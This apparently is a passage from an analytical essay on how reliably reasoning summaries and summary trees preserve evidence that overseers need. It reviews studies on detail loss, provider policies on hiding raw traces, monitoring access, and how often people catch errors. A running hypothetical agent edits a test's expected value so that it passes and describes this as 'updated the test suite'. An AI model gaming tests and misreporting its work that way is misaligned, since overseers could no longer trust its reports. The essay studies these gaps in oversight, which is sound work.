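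Real losses are unlikely to be independent, because some details are easier to drop than others. Suppose half of the telling details are striking enough that every summarizer keeps them, and the other half survive each level with probability 0.6. The first level still keeps 80% of the details on average. After four levels, all of the striking details remain but only 13% of the dull ones, so 56% survive overall. That is more than the 41% that would survive if losses were independent, but the lost details are the dull ones, which a person skimming the trace would also be most likely to miss.

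Dependence can also make the result worse than 41%. If the first summary turns "changed the expected value so that it passes" into "updated the test suite", the fact survives the first level, but in a form that the next summarizer has little reason to keep.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word news article and told it to pass on the important parts to the next AI agent. They gave the result to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and continued for 100 steps. They ran this chain 100 times and tracked 26 details. On average, 8.8 (34%) were left at the end.

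Only about nine of the 26 details were left after 20 steps, and the number hardly changed afterwards. If details had been lost independently at a constant rate that left 34% after 100 steps, about 21 would have remained after 20. The model quickly discarded the details it treated as unimportant and then kept passing on the rest.

Hedges disappeared fastest, with a half-life of one step. Percentages and quotations lasted only slightly longer, while the name of the city survived every time. This order is bad for an overseer, because the details in a trace that most resemble the city's name are the name of the project and the task, which the overseer already knows. A statement such as "I can't find the cause" is much more like a hedge, so it is likely to be lost early.

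In a second experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara started from ten texts about artificial sweeteners that ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain. After 100 steps, the differences in expressed certainty had shrunk by almost 90%, and all ten texts sounded moderately confident. The tentative texts had become more certain, which fits what Belem and colleagues found for single rewrites, but the most certain texts had become less so. Someone reading only the final texts could hardly tell a guess from an established fact. People who read them rated them as more credible and polished than the originals but remembered the facts less well.

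A chain of this kind repeatedly rewrites one short text, with no new material to fit in and no fixed limit on length, while a tree has only a few levels but removes much of the text at each one. The percentages therefore won't apply to trees, though the order in which information is lost may. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which worked mainly with chains of translations, also found that longer chains distorted the text more.

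Giving the summarizer the overseer's question can raise the retention rate. Wu and colleagues tried this in a small side experiment, adding a question about the book to the prompt at every level of the tree. Of 100 questions, 29 could then be answered from the final output, compared with 10 with ordinary summaries. Including partly correct answers, the counts were 37 and 22. These figures are rough, because the researchers judged the answers themselves and many of the questions seemed to belong to the wrong book. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the whole tree has to run again for each question. But an overseer often has a short list of standing questions, such as whether the agent edited any tests or spent any money, and could put them all in one prompt. That wouldn't help with kinds of misbehavior that nobody thought to ask about.

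### Errors in later book summaries

Better models soon made special training unnecessary. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-4 to summarize 100 recent books in two ways. One was hierarchical merging, the recursive method. The other was incremental updating, which keeps one running summary and revises it after each chunk, much as a monitor might follow an agent while it works. Annotators marked every passage that confused them, 353 in the merged summaries and 840 in the updated ones. Omissions were the most common cause of confusion with both methods. One summary, for example, mentioned "a mysterious man" without ever explaining who he was.

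These annotators read the summaries but not the books, so they could count GPT-4's omissions only if they left a visible gap in the summary.

Annotators in Chang and colleagues' study preferred the level of detail in incrementally updated summaries 83% of the time and in merged summaries 11% of the time. Updating might be expected to lose far more than merging, because an average book in the collection needs 93 chunks of 2,048 tokens, and a detail from the first chunk has to survive more than 90 revisions. The number of rewrites evidently doesn't determine how much a summary keeps.

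In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) did check summaries against the books. They hired 14 people who had already read at least one of 26 new works of fiction. These annotators judged 3,158 claims from summaries that five models made by hierarchical merging, and commented on each summary as a whole.

| Model | Chunk size in tokens | Claims judged faithful | Summaries criticized for omissions |
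|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 91% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78% | 65% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 78% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 72% | 85% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 69% | 65% |

Nine in ten of the claims in Claude 3 Opus's summaries were faithful to the book, but readers complained of omissions in half of those summaries. Depending on the model, between a third and two-thirds of summaries left out key events. The false claims were also hard to spot, because about half of them contradicted the book only indirectly, and a reader had to reason from several passages to notice the contradiction.

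Errors in book summaries seem to be mostly additions. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) classed 95% of the faithfulness errors in book summaries as content with no basis in the book, and 5% as misreadings of what the book says. In a tree of summaries, content added at the lowest level becomes part of the source for every level above.

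### What longer context windows have changed

Wu and colleagues had to cut books into small pieces because GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens. A model that can take in a million tokens doesn't need to cut up a 30,000-token trace. It can detect that the sandbox is the live database and connect the early password with the late login. It also doesn't pass the text through several levels of summary, so losses can't compound between them. A monitor can now check a summary against the entire trace, which is the comparison Wu and colleagues wanted to make but couldn't.

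A single pass still has to leave out nearly everything. Going from 30,000 tokens to 400 shrinks the text 75-fold, and there is no reason to expect the same retention rate from that step as from one that shrinks the text five-fold. Part of the loss that seems to come from using many levels is therefore due to the final text being so short.

Models may also use a long input unevenly. Kim and colleagues found that at least a fifth of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus, which often received the whole book at once, gave too much weight to the ending. When Chang and colleagues gave Claude 2 chunks of 88,000 tokens, its summary of a family saga left out the whole story of the first generation. Such a summarizer could miss a shortcut that an agent took early and never mentioned again.

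There is little direct evidence on how chunk size affects summaries. For Claude 2, increasing chunks from 2,048 to 88,000 tokens raised the share of sentences without coherence errors from 79% to 91% with incremental updating, but made no real difference with merging. That score doesn't measure whether the summary matches the book. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4 with small chunks was as faithful as GPT-4 Turbo with large ones and drew fewer complaints about omissions, but the models differ in other ways too. These models date from 2023 or early 2024, and current ones may well handle long inputs better.

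Larger bodies of text still don't fit in a context window. If each of the billing company's 4,000 weekly sessions produced 30,000 tokens, the total would be 120 million, far beyond a million-token window. A weekly report would need at least two levels of summaries, which could lose the connection between a password that turns up in one session and a login that happens in another. Researchers who work on books also still use recursive summarization. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) used both merging and updating for books that exceed a model's context window.

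### Following a claim back to the text

Recursive summarization has an advantage over a single pass because it leaves a record of intermediate summaries. Wu and colleagues point out that a person with access to these summaries can trace an isolated fact in the final summary back to the original text. The person finds the fact in one of the summaries that fed into the final one, then in one from the level below, and so on down to a passage of the book. For an average book in their experiment, this would mean reading about 4,000 tokens, which takes about twelve minutes, while their labelers needed more than twelve hours for the whole book.

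This works well for catching additions and distortions. A reader who doubts the marriage proposal in *Pride and Prejudice* can trace it down to the passage, read on for a page, and find the dance. If a claim has no basis in the text, the reader can trace it to a leaf summary whose passage doesn't contain it, which also shows the level where the mistake entered.

Broad claims are harder to match to specific passages. Annotators working for Kim and colleagues had trouble finding quotations for statements about a book's themes or style, and one remarked, "I could recite the entire book." When Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo check claims automatically, it did worse with only the passages annotators had cited as evidence than with the whole book. The claim "The agent made no payments" is similarly hard to support with quotations from a trace, because no single passage supports it.

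A reviewer with more time can also read a lower level of the tree in full. When Wu and colleagues had another model answer questions from their summaries, it answered better when it read the summaries one level below the top. The table below applies their chunk sizes and length limits to the 30,000-token trace, which would need 50 leaf summaries, five summaries above those, and a final one. It assumes independent losses and a retention rate of 0.8 at each level.

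| What the reviewer reads | Longest reading time | Chance that it includes the telling detail |
|---|---|---|
| The final summary | 1 minute | 51% |
| The five summaries below it | 3 minutes | 64% |
| All 50 leaf summaries | 20 minutes | 80% |
| The raw trace | 94 minutes | 100% |

On these assumptions, reading the leaf summaries is a good use of twenty minutes, since the reviewer could read only about a fifth of the raw trace in that time. A reviewer who already suspects something could start with the leaf summaries.

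But tracing has to start from a claim, so it doesn't help a reviewer look for a fact that the final summary omits. If that summary doesn't mention the edited test, the reviewer has no reason to go down that branch of the tree, even when a summary two levels below describes the edit plainly. And if the leaf summary left the edit out, the reviewer could read every summary in the tree without finding it, because only the raw chunk would still contain the line about changing the expected value.

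## The reasoning summaries that deployed models show

A reviewer with a tree of summaries can trace a claim back to the original text, but customers who use a model through OpenAI, Google or Anthropic usually can't, because these companies provide a summary of the model's reasoning without the raw trace. Often they provide the summary only on request.

### From the raw trace to the screen

Suppose the billing company's agent runs on one of Anthropic's Claude models, and the company has asked for summaries. The agent writes 30,000 tokens of reasoning, a summarizer condenses them, and the company's software receives the result in a field labeled "thinking". Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers whose software sends requests to Claude through its API, confirms that the summarizer is a different model from the one doing the work.

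The software also receives a long string of characters that Anthropic calls a signature. It contains the full reasoning in encrypted form. The company running the software can store the string but can't read it.

The encrypted copy lets an agent continue its earlier reasoning after it stops to run a program. The company's software sends the signature back with the program's output, and Anthropic's server decrypts it and restores the original reasoning. The model never receives the summary, so a mistake in it can't mislead the agent, but the agent can't correct it either. If the summary wrongly includes a check of last year's invoices, the reviewer may rely on that check for the rest of the session, while the agent works from reasoning that doesn't contain it.

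Summaries can appear while the model is still thinking. According to Google's guide *Gemini thinking*, developers can choose either a single summary with the answer or rolling summaries as the model works. Anthropic's summaries can also arrive bit by bit. Rolling summaries have the same weakness as summaries of the early chunks in a tree, because the summarizer has to report that an agent found a password before anyone knows whether the agent will use it.

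Customers can find out roughly how much a summary leaves out. All three companies charge for the full reasoning, and OpenAI and Google report the exact number of reasoning tokens with each response. If the reasoning takes 30,000 tokens and the summary takes 400, the summary is a little over 1% of the length of the trace. This comparison doesn't show what was left out, but readers of most other summaries don't get even this much information.

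The sample summaries in the companies' documentation are written in the first person, which makes them easy to mistake for quotations. OpenAI's sample for a question about the capital of France includes "I want to keep it brief and to the point" and mentions adding a hint of Parisian charm. In Google Cloud's *Thinking*, a guide to the same Gemini models for business customers, the summary for a simple quadratic equation includes "My gut tells me to try factoring". A reader can't tell whether the model wrote anything like these sentences or the summarizer added them.

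On some recent Claude models, the thinking field can also contain short progress updates that the model writes for the user between tool calls. In Anthropic's example, the model reports the cause of a login failure and names the file it is about to edit. These updates resemble the agent's closing account because the model writes both for an audience. Anthropic returns a shortened version of each update and says that, in the setting that shows reasoning summaries, the updates are indistinguishable from the summaries. A reviewer who wants to compare what the agent told the user with what it wrote for itself may therefore end up comparing two messages to the user.

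### How providers came to show summaries

OpenAI introduced this arrangement in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model, hiding the raw trace and showing users a summary. By contrast, anyone who runs an open-weight reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B, on their own computers can read everything it writes.

In 2025, Google stopped showing users Gemini 2.5 Pro's raw reasoning and showed them summaries instead. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports that developers on Google's forum called this a "massive regression". They had used the raw reasoning to find where a model went wrong and to adjust their instructions. Without it, one developer had to guess why the model failed.

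Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, replied that the change was "purely cosmetic" and didn't affect the model's performance, and that very few users of the Gemini app read the thoughts. He may well have been right about the app, but the people complaining were developers, who did read them. Kilpatrick accepted that developers had uses for raw thoughts and said Google could explore bringing them back to AI Studio, its website for developers. He also said the summaries were a first step towards providing reasoning through the API, which hadn't been possible before. In August 2026 that API still returned only summaries.

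Anthropic made a similar change with Claude 4 in May 2025. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, which covers the Claude models that Amazon hosts, says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returns its full thinking, while Claude 4 models return summaries. The difference was small at first, because most Claude 4 traces were short enough for Anthropic to show in full. The June 2025 version of Anthropic's *Extended thinking* warned that the company might change how it summarized thinking.

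Later Claude models don't return even a summary of their reasoning unless the customer requests one. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* listed this as the default for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. By late 2026 it was the default for every Claude model newer than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This probably explains why Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 returned no thinking in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*. The researchers could have changed a setting to get summaries, but they couldn't have gotten the raw traces that way.

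OpenAI's policy on showing raw reasoning depends on the model. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks companies that host this open-weight model to return its raw chain of thought unless the customer opts out. It also says that OpenAI's own hosted models won't offer this "for the time being". OpenAI can't hide the reasoning of gpt-oss when the model runs on someone else's computers.

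### What each provider exposes

Sources disagree about whether Anthropic's API returns raw reasoning. *When the Chain Breaks* lists it as doing so in a table of what seven providers exposed in March 2026, with Claude Opus 4 as the example. But Anthropic and Amazon both describe summaries for that model, and Anthropic's current guide states, "No display setting returns the raw chain of thought."

The mistake is understandable. The table counts reasoning as raw if the API returns a model-generated trace in its own field, with a name such as "thinking". Anthropic's field has that name but contains a summary. Anyone who tried Claude 4 on short problems in its first months may also have received complete traces.

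The table below corrects that entry. The API entries are based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 and Google's from August 2026. All the other entries, including the whole apps column, are from March 2026 and may have changed since.

| Provider | What the API returns | What the app shows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A summary, if the customer asks for one | Summary |
| Google | A summary, if the customer asks for one, and an encrypted copy of the reasoning | Summary |
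| Anthropic | A summary, which newer models return only on request, and an encrypted copy of the reasoning | Summary |
| xAI | No readable reasoning | Summary |
| DeepSeek | Raw trace | Raw trace |
| Qwen | Raw trace | Raw trace |
| Mistral | Raw trace | Raw trace |

OpenAI also returns an encrypted copy of the reasoning to customers who don't let it store their conversations. The entry for xAI fits the later finding by researchers that Grok-4.6 returned its thinking in encrypted form. *When the Chain Breaks* counts an encrypted trace as no access, which is reasonable for an overseer who has no key.

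The table describes standard access. Large customers might negotiate different terms, so some may receive raw traces from these companies.

Google's documentation is somewhat inconsistent. Near the top of its guide, Google Cloud says customers can view the "full thinking process" in Agent Studio, its tool for building agents. Further down, it says Agent Studio shows thought summaries by default, in a panel labeled Thoughts. The second description is more specific and agrees with the rest of Google's documentation, so "full" is probably loose wording.

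Suppose the billing company never changed the default setting and discovers the edited test a month later. Its logs will contain the commands the agent ran, each preceded by an empty thinking field and an encrypted string that the company can't read. The company would have summaries to investigate only if it had requested them before the agent started work. Anthropic recommends leaving the text out when an application doesn't display it to users, because the answer then starts to appear sooner. The company pays for the reasoning either way. A slightly faster answer seems a poor reason for an overseer to give up the only readable account of how the agent reached it.

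An empty summary field can be hard to interpret, even when summaries are switched on. Google's *Gemini thinking*, in the version for a newer API, says a summary might be missing because the customer turned summaries off, the model didn't reason enough to need one, or the reasoning was in a form such as images. In the last case, an overseer would be wrong to conclude from the empty field that the model hadn't reasoned.

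A customer may not be able to get around these limits by asking the model to explain itself. Asking several recent Claude models to include their internal reasoning in an answer may lead to a refusal, and any explanation they did include would be another account given at the end. OpenAI may also require organizations to verify their identity before they can get summaries from its latest models.

### What providers say about accuracy

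Anthropic says summarization "preserves the key ideas of Claude's thinking process". Google says its summaries offer insights into the model's reasoning, and recommends reading them carefully when a model gives an unexpected result. OpenAI describes some of its summarizers as more detailed than others. None of these statements includes an error rate or an estimate of how often a summary leaves out something important.

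The phrase "key ideas" also leaves the summary's purpose unspecified. A summary that reported the repaired refund code but omitted the edited test could still fit Anthropic's description.

Google's advice to check the summary after an unexpected result is more useful for some problems than for others. A summary may well reveal that Gemini misunderstood the task, since the misunderstanding will have shaped everything that followed. But it is unlikely to identify the one invoice out of 400 that Gemini copied wrongly.

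These summarizers have purposes besides informing the reader. Anthropic says that showing a summary helps prevent misuse, and OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says that OpenAI exposes reasoning only in summarized form "for safety". Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, pointed out to VentureBeat that hiding raw traces also makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on them. A step that would help a competitor copy the model's method may also be one a reviewer needs to find a mistake. None of the companies says how its summarizer treats such steps, so it isn't clear how much summaries leave out for this reason.

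Kambhampati was skeptical about raw traces too. He said that most users can't understand them, and that DeepSeek-R1 produces thirty pages of "pseudo-English" while solving a simple planning problem. He expected summaries to be easier to understand, and compared them to his teaching, where he might solve a new problem with many false starts but then explain the solution in whatever way helps his students most. Students don't need to see the false starts, but a summary that leaves them out may hide from an overseer why an agent took a shortcut.

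Differences between summarizers make it risky to compare models by their summaries. OpenAI offers a concise summarizer for its computer-use model and a detailed one for o4-mini. If o4-mini's summaries mention more doubts than the computer-use model's, its reasoning may have contained more doubts, or its summarizer may have left fewer out. The same problem affects comparisons over time. If an agent's summaries mention failed tests half as often as last month, the agent may have improved, or the provider may have changed the summarizer.

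In Anthropic's older models, up to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the thinking text is more detailed at the start than later on, which Anthropic says helps people who write prompts. The extra detail is less useful to an overseer if agents tend to cheat late in a task. The opening lines are also likely to be about the user's request, which the overseer already knows. Claude Mythos Preview condenses its reasoning from the start.

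### Comparing the summaries with the traces

People outside the company that deploys a model can rarely measure a summary's fidelity in the obvious way, by comparing it with the raw trace, because they rarely have both. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish summaries but don't release the raw traces, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral release the traces, so there is no provider summary to check.

Some direct evidence comes from a 2026 security paper that compared commercial summaries with the hidden reasoning. The summaries were a fraction of the reasoning's length, and one stated as fact something the model had only tentatively recalled. Belem and colleagues measured the same shift from tentative to certain in single sentences, but one case can't show how common it is in deployed summaries.

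Researchers can also run an open-weight model, keep its traces, and have another model summarize them. This is a good way to study summarization in general, but it can't establish the retention rate of the summarizer that Anthropic or Google uses, because that rate depends on the particular model and prompt. Two summaries of the same trace could differ greatly, since one of the prompts quoted earlier called for failed attempts and another removed them.

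In Google Cloud's guide, the sample summary for the equation x² + 4x + 4 = 0 is more than 300 words long and includes three methods of solution and a final check. The same guide reports that Gemini Flash models use about 900 thinking tokens, or some 675 words, to solve that equation. The summary came from a Gemini Pro model, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a summary of a very short trace can keep about half of the trace's length. At that proportion, a summary of a 30,000-token trace would be more than 11,000 words long, which most people would consider too long for a summary.

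An error-checking tool can't fill this gap. *When the Chain Breaks* presents ReasonDiag, a program that looks for factual and logical errors in the individual steps of a trace. Its developers say it can also work on the summaries that Claude and ChatGPT show, though in less detail. But then it is checking the summarizer's sentences. If the summary gives only the total of the invoices, the program can't find a copying mistake in the steps left out. It could also attribute to the agent an error that the summarizer introduced.

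Providers could measure fidelity fairly easily, because they have both the raw trace and the summary for every request. For example, a company could take 1,000 traces in which a known sentence reveals a problem, run its usual summarizer on them, and count how many summaries still report the problem. If 800 did, the retention rate would be about 80%, with a margin of error of roughly 2.5 percentage points. The company could publish this result without releasing any raw traces. Customers could then compare the retention rate with the share of a trace they would have time to read, and judge how much to rely on the summaries.

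### What the developers' own monitors read

A company that shows customers only summaries may still let its own monitors read the raw traces. It has the traces, since it produces the summaries from them. Anthropic's server also decrypts the full reasoning whenever an agent resumes work after using a tool.

The companies have said less about their monitors than about what customers receive. The best evidence for OpenAI is its own study, *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, in which monitors read the chain of thought itself. OpenAI can therefore give raw reasoning to a monitor, and it knows that this helps. The study doesn't show what monitors read in every OpenAI product or how much traffic they cover.

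Anthropic's API sometimes returns a block of thinking that Anthropic has encrypted for safety reasons, with no readable text. Something must have identified that passage as unsuitable, which suggests that an automated check reads at least some of the reasoning before the customer receives a summary of the rest. But filtering out unsuitable text is different from monitoring for misbehavior, and a company could do either without the other.

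Google's guides to the Gemini API describe what customers can access, so they don't establish what Google's monitors read. AISI says that frontier AI agents typically check one another's actions and reasoning text, but it doesn't name a company or product.

If a customer such as the billing company builds its own monitor for a hosted Claude, Gemini or GPT model, standard access lets that monitor read the agent's actions, its answers and the provider's summary of its reasoning. In the same session, the provider's monitor might read "I'll change the expected value so that it passes" in the raw reasoning while the company's monitor reads "updated the test suite" in the summary. If only the provider's monitor raises an alarm, the company will find out only if the provider tells it.

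## How well people find errors from a summary

Even when a summary keeps the detail that reveals an error, the reader has to recognize what it means. The earlier comparison of summaries with partial reading assumed that people do this 90% of the time. Experiments with real readers suggest that this figure is often too high, for raw traces as well as summaries.

### Accepting wrong answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people real summaries of a model's reasoning and tested whether they judged its answers correctly. They recruited high-school graduates online and showed each of them eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Participants had to decide whether DeepSeek-R1's answer to each problem was right, and four of the eight answers were wrong.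 Most participants knew enough science to follow an argument but not enough to solve the problems. The study paid them $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

The study assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw R1's raw trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace in under 250 words, written by the small model GPT-4o-mini. The last two groups read explanations by another model that was given only the question and the answer. One of these groups read a one-sided explanation, with reasons the answer was right, and the other read a two-sided explanation, with reasons for and against it.

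| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (95% interval) | Correct judgments | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% (44–64%) | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% (44–63%) | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% (41–61%) | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% (48–67%) | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% (37–57%) | 60.4% | 40.9% |

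People who read the summary accepted 51% of the wrong answers, and people who saw no reasoning accepted 54%. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the difference has a margin of error of roughly 14 points. The summary may have made people somewhat better or somewhat worse at rejecting wrong answers. A study of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more.

The raw trace didn't help people reject wrong answers either. It did seem to help them recognize right ones, since they accepted 75% of right answers when they had the trace and 60% when they didn't. This helps someone who wants an answer, but an overseer mainly needs to catch mistakes.

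False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. In Palod and colleagues' results, it was highest among people who saw only the answer, yet they conclude that traces, summaries and one-sided explanations create false trust. They attribute the high rate to those participants' limited knowledge, although the other groups came from the same population. They also write that, compared with the answer alone, only the two-sided explanation led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones. The summary also did both, but by margins too small to mean much.

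The two-sided explanation has the best results in the table, but the evidence for it is fragile. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and problems, the odds of a correct judgment were 28% lower with the answer alone than with the two-sided explanation (95% interval 3% to 47%). In a direct comparison of the two accuracy rates, the two-sided explanation led by seven points, with an interval from three points behind to 17 ahead. The evidence that one-sided explanations mislead people is clearer. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with a one-sided explanation as with a two-sided one (interval 1.11 to 2.70). With a summary, they were 1.17 times as high as with a two-sided explanation (0.76 to 1.82), which is compatible with no difference.

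False trust also depends on how good the model is. If p is the share of the model's answers that are right, r is the chance that a reader accepts a right answer, and w is the chance that a reader accepts a wrong one, then

False trust = (1 − p)w / [(1 − p)w + pr]

For the summary group, p was 0.5, w was 0.51 and r was 0.66, which gives a false trust of 43.6%. If the model were right 95% of the time and readers behaved the same way, false trust would fall to about 4%, but readers would still accept 51% of the wrong answers. An overseer should therefore pay more attention to w than to false trust. If 200 of the billing company's 4,000 weekly sessions ended in a wrong result, a reviewer who accepted wrong answers at this rate would approve about 102 of them.

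A summary's effect may depend on what its reader already knows. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. With a summary, 79% of judgments were correct when participants said they knew the solution, 52% when they thought they might find it, and 57% when they said they couldn't solve the problem. The middle group did better with the raw trace (62%) or the two-sided explanation (64%), and Palod and colleagues conclude that short accounts of the reasoning are most likely to mislead them. That is plausible, since someone who half understands a method might recognize its name and stop checking. But the 200 judgments were split among three levels of knowledge, so there were few at each level, and the middle group did worst with the answer alone (47%).

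One of the problems asks for the value of an integral. R1's trace shows two rounds of integration by parts line by line, but the summary gives only the method and the result, joined by the words "After performing the necessary calculations, we find". R1's answer, π²/4 − 2, was right. A sign error in the second round would have led to π²/4 + 2, which was also among the options, and the summary could have been identical except for that sign. A reader who suspected a mistake would have had no calculation in the summary to check.

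### Noticing an error and locating it

Palod and colleagues asked only whether an answer was right, but Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, also asked where the reasoning went wrong. Their 50 participants were recruited in university classes, so most were presumably students. They read GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic problems, factual questions and logic puzzles. The solutions averaged about four steps.

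GPT-5 solved each problem in six formats. Lim and colleagues kept only the problems for which all six solutions reached the right answer, then changed one calculation or premise in some of the solutions. Participants picked the step they thought contained an error, or chose "No error" or "I cannot determine".

| Format | Noticed an error | Located it | False alarms on correct solutions | Votes for most helpful |
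|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 (96%) | 15 of 26 (58%) | 3 of 24 (13%) | 3 |
| Step by step | 22 of 24 (92%) | 21 of 24 (88%) | 2 of 26 (8%) | 11 |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 43 of 46 (93%) | 30 of 46 (65%) | 13 of 104 (13%) | 0 |
| A plan, then the solution | 23 of 24 (96%) | 12 of 24 (50%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 13 |
| A series of smaller questions | 24 of 26 (92%) | 19 of 26 (73%) | 5 of 24 (21%) | 11 |
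| A general template applied to the problem | 26 of 27 (96%) | 12 of 27 (44%) | 4 of 23 (17%) | 7 |

The first column counts "I cannot determine" as noticing an error. Lim and colleagues calculate localization only among readers who named a step, so their percentages are somewhat higher than those in the second column.

Readers noticed more than nine in ten errors in every format, but the share they located ranged from 44% to 88%. Even with only about four steps to choose from, they often knew that something was wrong without knowing where. Of the 109 answers that picked the right step, only 43 also gave the right type of error.

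The plain step-by-step format was best for locating errors. Lim and colleagues report no significance tests for these comparisons, but a standard calculation puts the true success rate between 69% and 96% for the step-by-step format and between 28% and 63% for the template. That difference is probably real, but the step-by-step format's lead over the series of smaller questions could easily be chance.

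Other differences in the table are too small to conclude much from. Lim and colleagues emphasize that the series of smaller questions produced 2.7 times the false-alarm rate of the step-by-step format, but this compares five false alarms with two. They also describe a mismatch between the formats people prefer and those that help them most. The plan-first format got the most votes, 13, and readers located only half the errors in it, but the step-by-step format got 11 votes.

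The detection rates probably overstate how often an ordinary reader would find an error, because each participant saw the same problem in all six formats, some with a planted error and some without. Someone who had just read a solution that ended in 18 might notice that the next one ended in 20. The billing company's reviewer gets one summary of one session, with no error-free version to compare it with.

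These formats are more like the closing account that an agent writes for its user than like a reasoning summary or a raw trace. They aren't reasoning summaries because GPT-5 wrote each solution in response to a prompt, and no summarizer condensed a longer text. They aren't raw traces because OpenAI doesn't provide GPT-5's raw chain of thought. Still, the results suggest that readers may find a faulty step more easily when a summary goes through the steps in order than when it opens with a plan or a general method.

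### Gaps that readers don't see

Summaries mostly leave things out, and people find omissions harder to notice than other flaws. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues had 800 online workers each read one example of a model's reasoning about whether the behavior in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. Some examples were sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, introduced a contradiction or added an invented detail.

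Participants reported an error in 69% of cases with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail, and 39% of those with an omission (95% interval 33% to 47%). They also reported errors in 16% of the sound cases, so some who seemed to catch an omission may have been suspicious for another reason. They had the picture and the text in front of them, so they could in principle work out what the reasoning had skipped, which someone with only a provider's summary can't do.

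Omissions lowered trust only slightly. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their trust in the system at 3.23 after sound reasoning, 2.86 after reasoning with an omission, and 2.33 or lower after a contradiction or an invented detail.

Words such as "definitely" and "obvious" also reduced the odds that a participant would report an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, which would take a detection rate of 40% down to 29%. They barely changed how much people agreed with the model or trusted it. Belem and colleagues found that models tend to raise the certainty of what they rewrite, so a summary could leave out a step and also make its reader less likely to look for it. Park and colleagues didn't test summaries, and their moral questions have no answer key, so the percentages may be different for errors such as an edited test or a wrong total.

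In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) examined how complete a summary can seem. They showed people five factual questions, each with a short list of facts, a model's answer and some reasoning. One group of 25 read DeepSeek-R1's raw traces, and another read GPT-4o-mini's summaries of such traces, each under 100 words. Everyone rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

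On the statement that the reasoning had "no major gaps or missing reasoning steps", readers gave the raw traces 3.33 and the summaries 4.54. Unless the summarizer added reasoning of its own, a summary must have at least as many missing steps as the trace it came from, and a summary of under 100 words almost certainly has more. Readers may have been rating how smoothly the text moved from one point to the next, which a summarizer can improve by cutting the awkward parts.

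### Whether clearer means safer

Bhambri and colleagues wanted to know whether the reasoning that is best for training a small model is also the reasoning people understand best. It wasn't. Three of the four small models they trained learned most from R1's raw traces, which people rated lowest. A third group of readers saw explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the traces, and a fourth saw short traces that a simple program had assembled from the relevant facts. On whether they could follow each step without confusion, people gave the raw traces 3.46, the explanations 4.28, the summaries 4.54 and the program's traces 4.84. (The paper calls these figures medians, though they look more like averages.)

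Summaries were also less frustrating than raw traces (2.04 vs. 4.58) and took significantly less effort. They were less mentally demanding (2.87 vs. 4.65), but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. These results fit Kambhampati's prediction to VentureBeat that people would find summaries easier to understand.

This study can't show whether easier text improves oversight, because participants never had to decide whether an answer was right. GPT-4o-mini also worked from traces that had led to right answers, so there were probably no wrong answers to catch. Palod and colleagues used the same reasoning model and the same summarizer, which makes a rough comparison possible.

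| What people read | Could follow each step, out of 5 (Bhambri and colleagues) | Called it helpful (Palod and colleagues) | Correct judgments (Palod and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | 3.46 | 56.5% | 60.5% |
| Summary | 4.54 | 64.0% | 57.5% |
| One-sided explanation | 4.28 | 83.0% | 58.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | Not tested | 72.4% | 60.4% |

The accuracy figures in the last column are all within about three points of each other, and each has a margin of error of roughly seven points. They therefore give no clear evidence that people were more accurate with summaries and explanations than with raw traces, even though the reasoning was clearer. People called one-sided explanations helpful more often than any other kind, but they also accepted the most wrong answers with them.

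The way people used their feeling of being helped is more troubling. Palod and colleagues' percentages let us calculate how many wrong answers people accepted when they called the reasoning helpful and when they didn't.

| What people read | Wrong answers accepted when they called it helpful | Wrong answers accepted when they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | 43 of 51 (84%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |
| Summary | 44 of 62 (71%) | 7 of 38 (18%) |
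| One-sided explanation | 49 of 82 (60%) | 9 of 18 (50%) |
| Two-sided explanation | 30 of 66 (45%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

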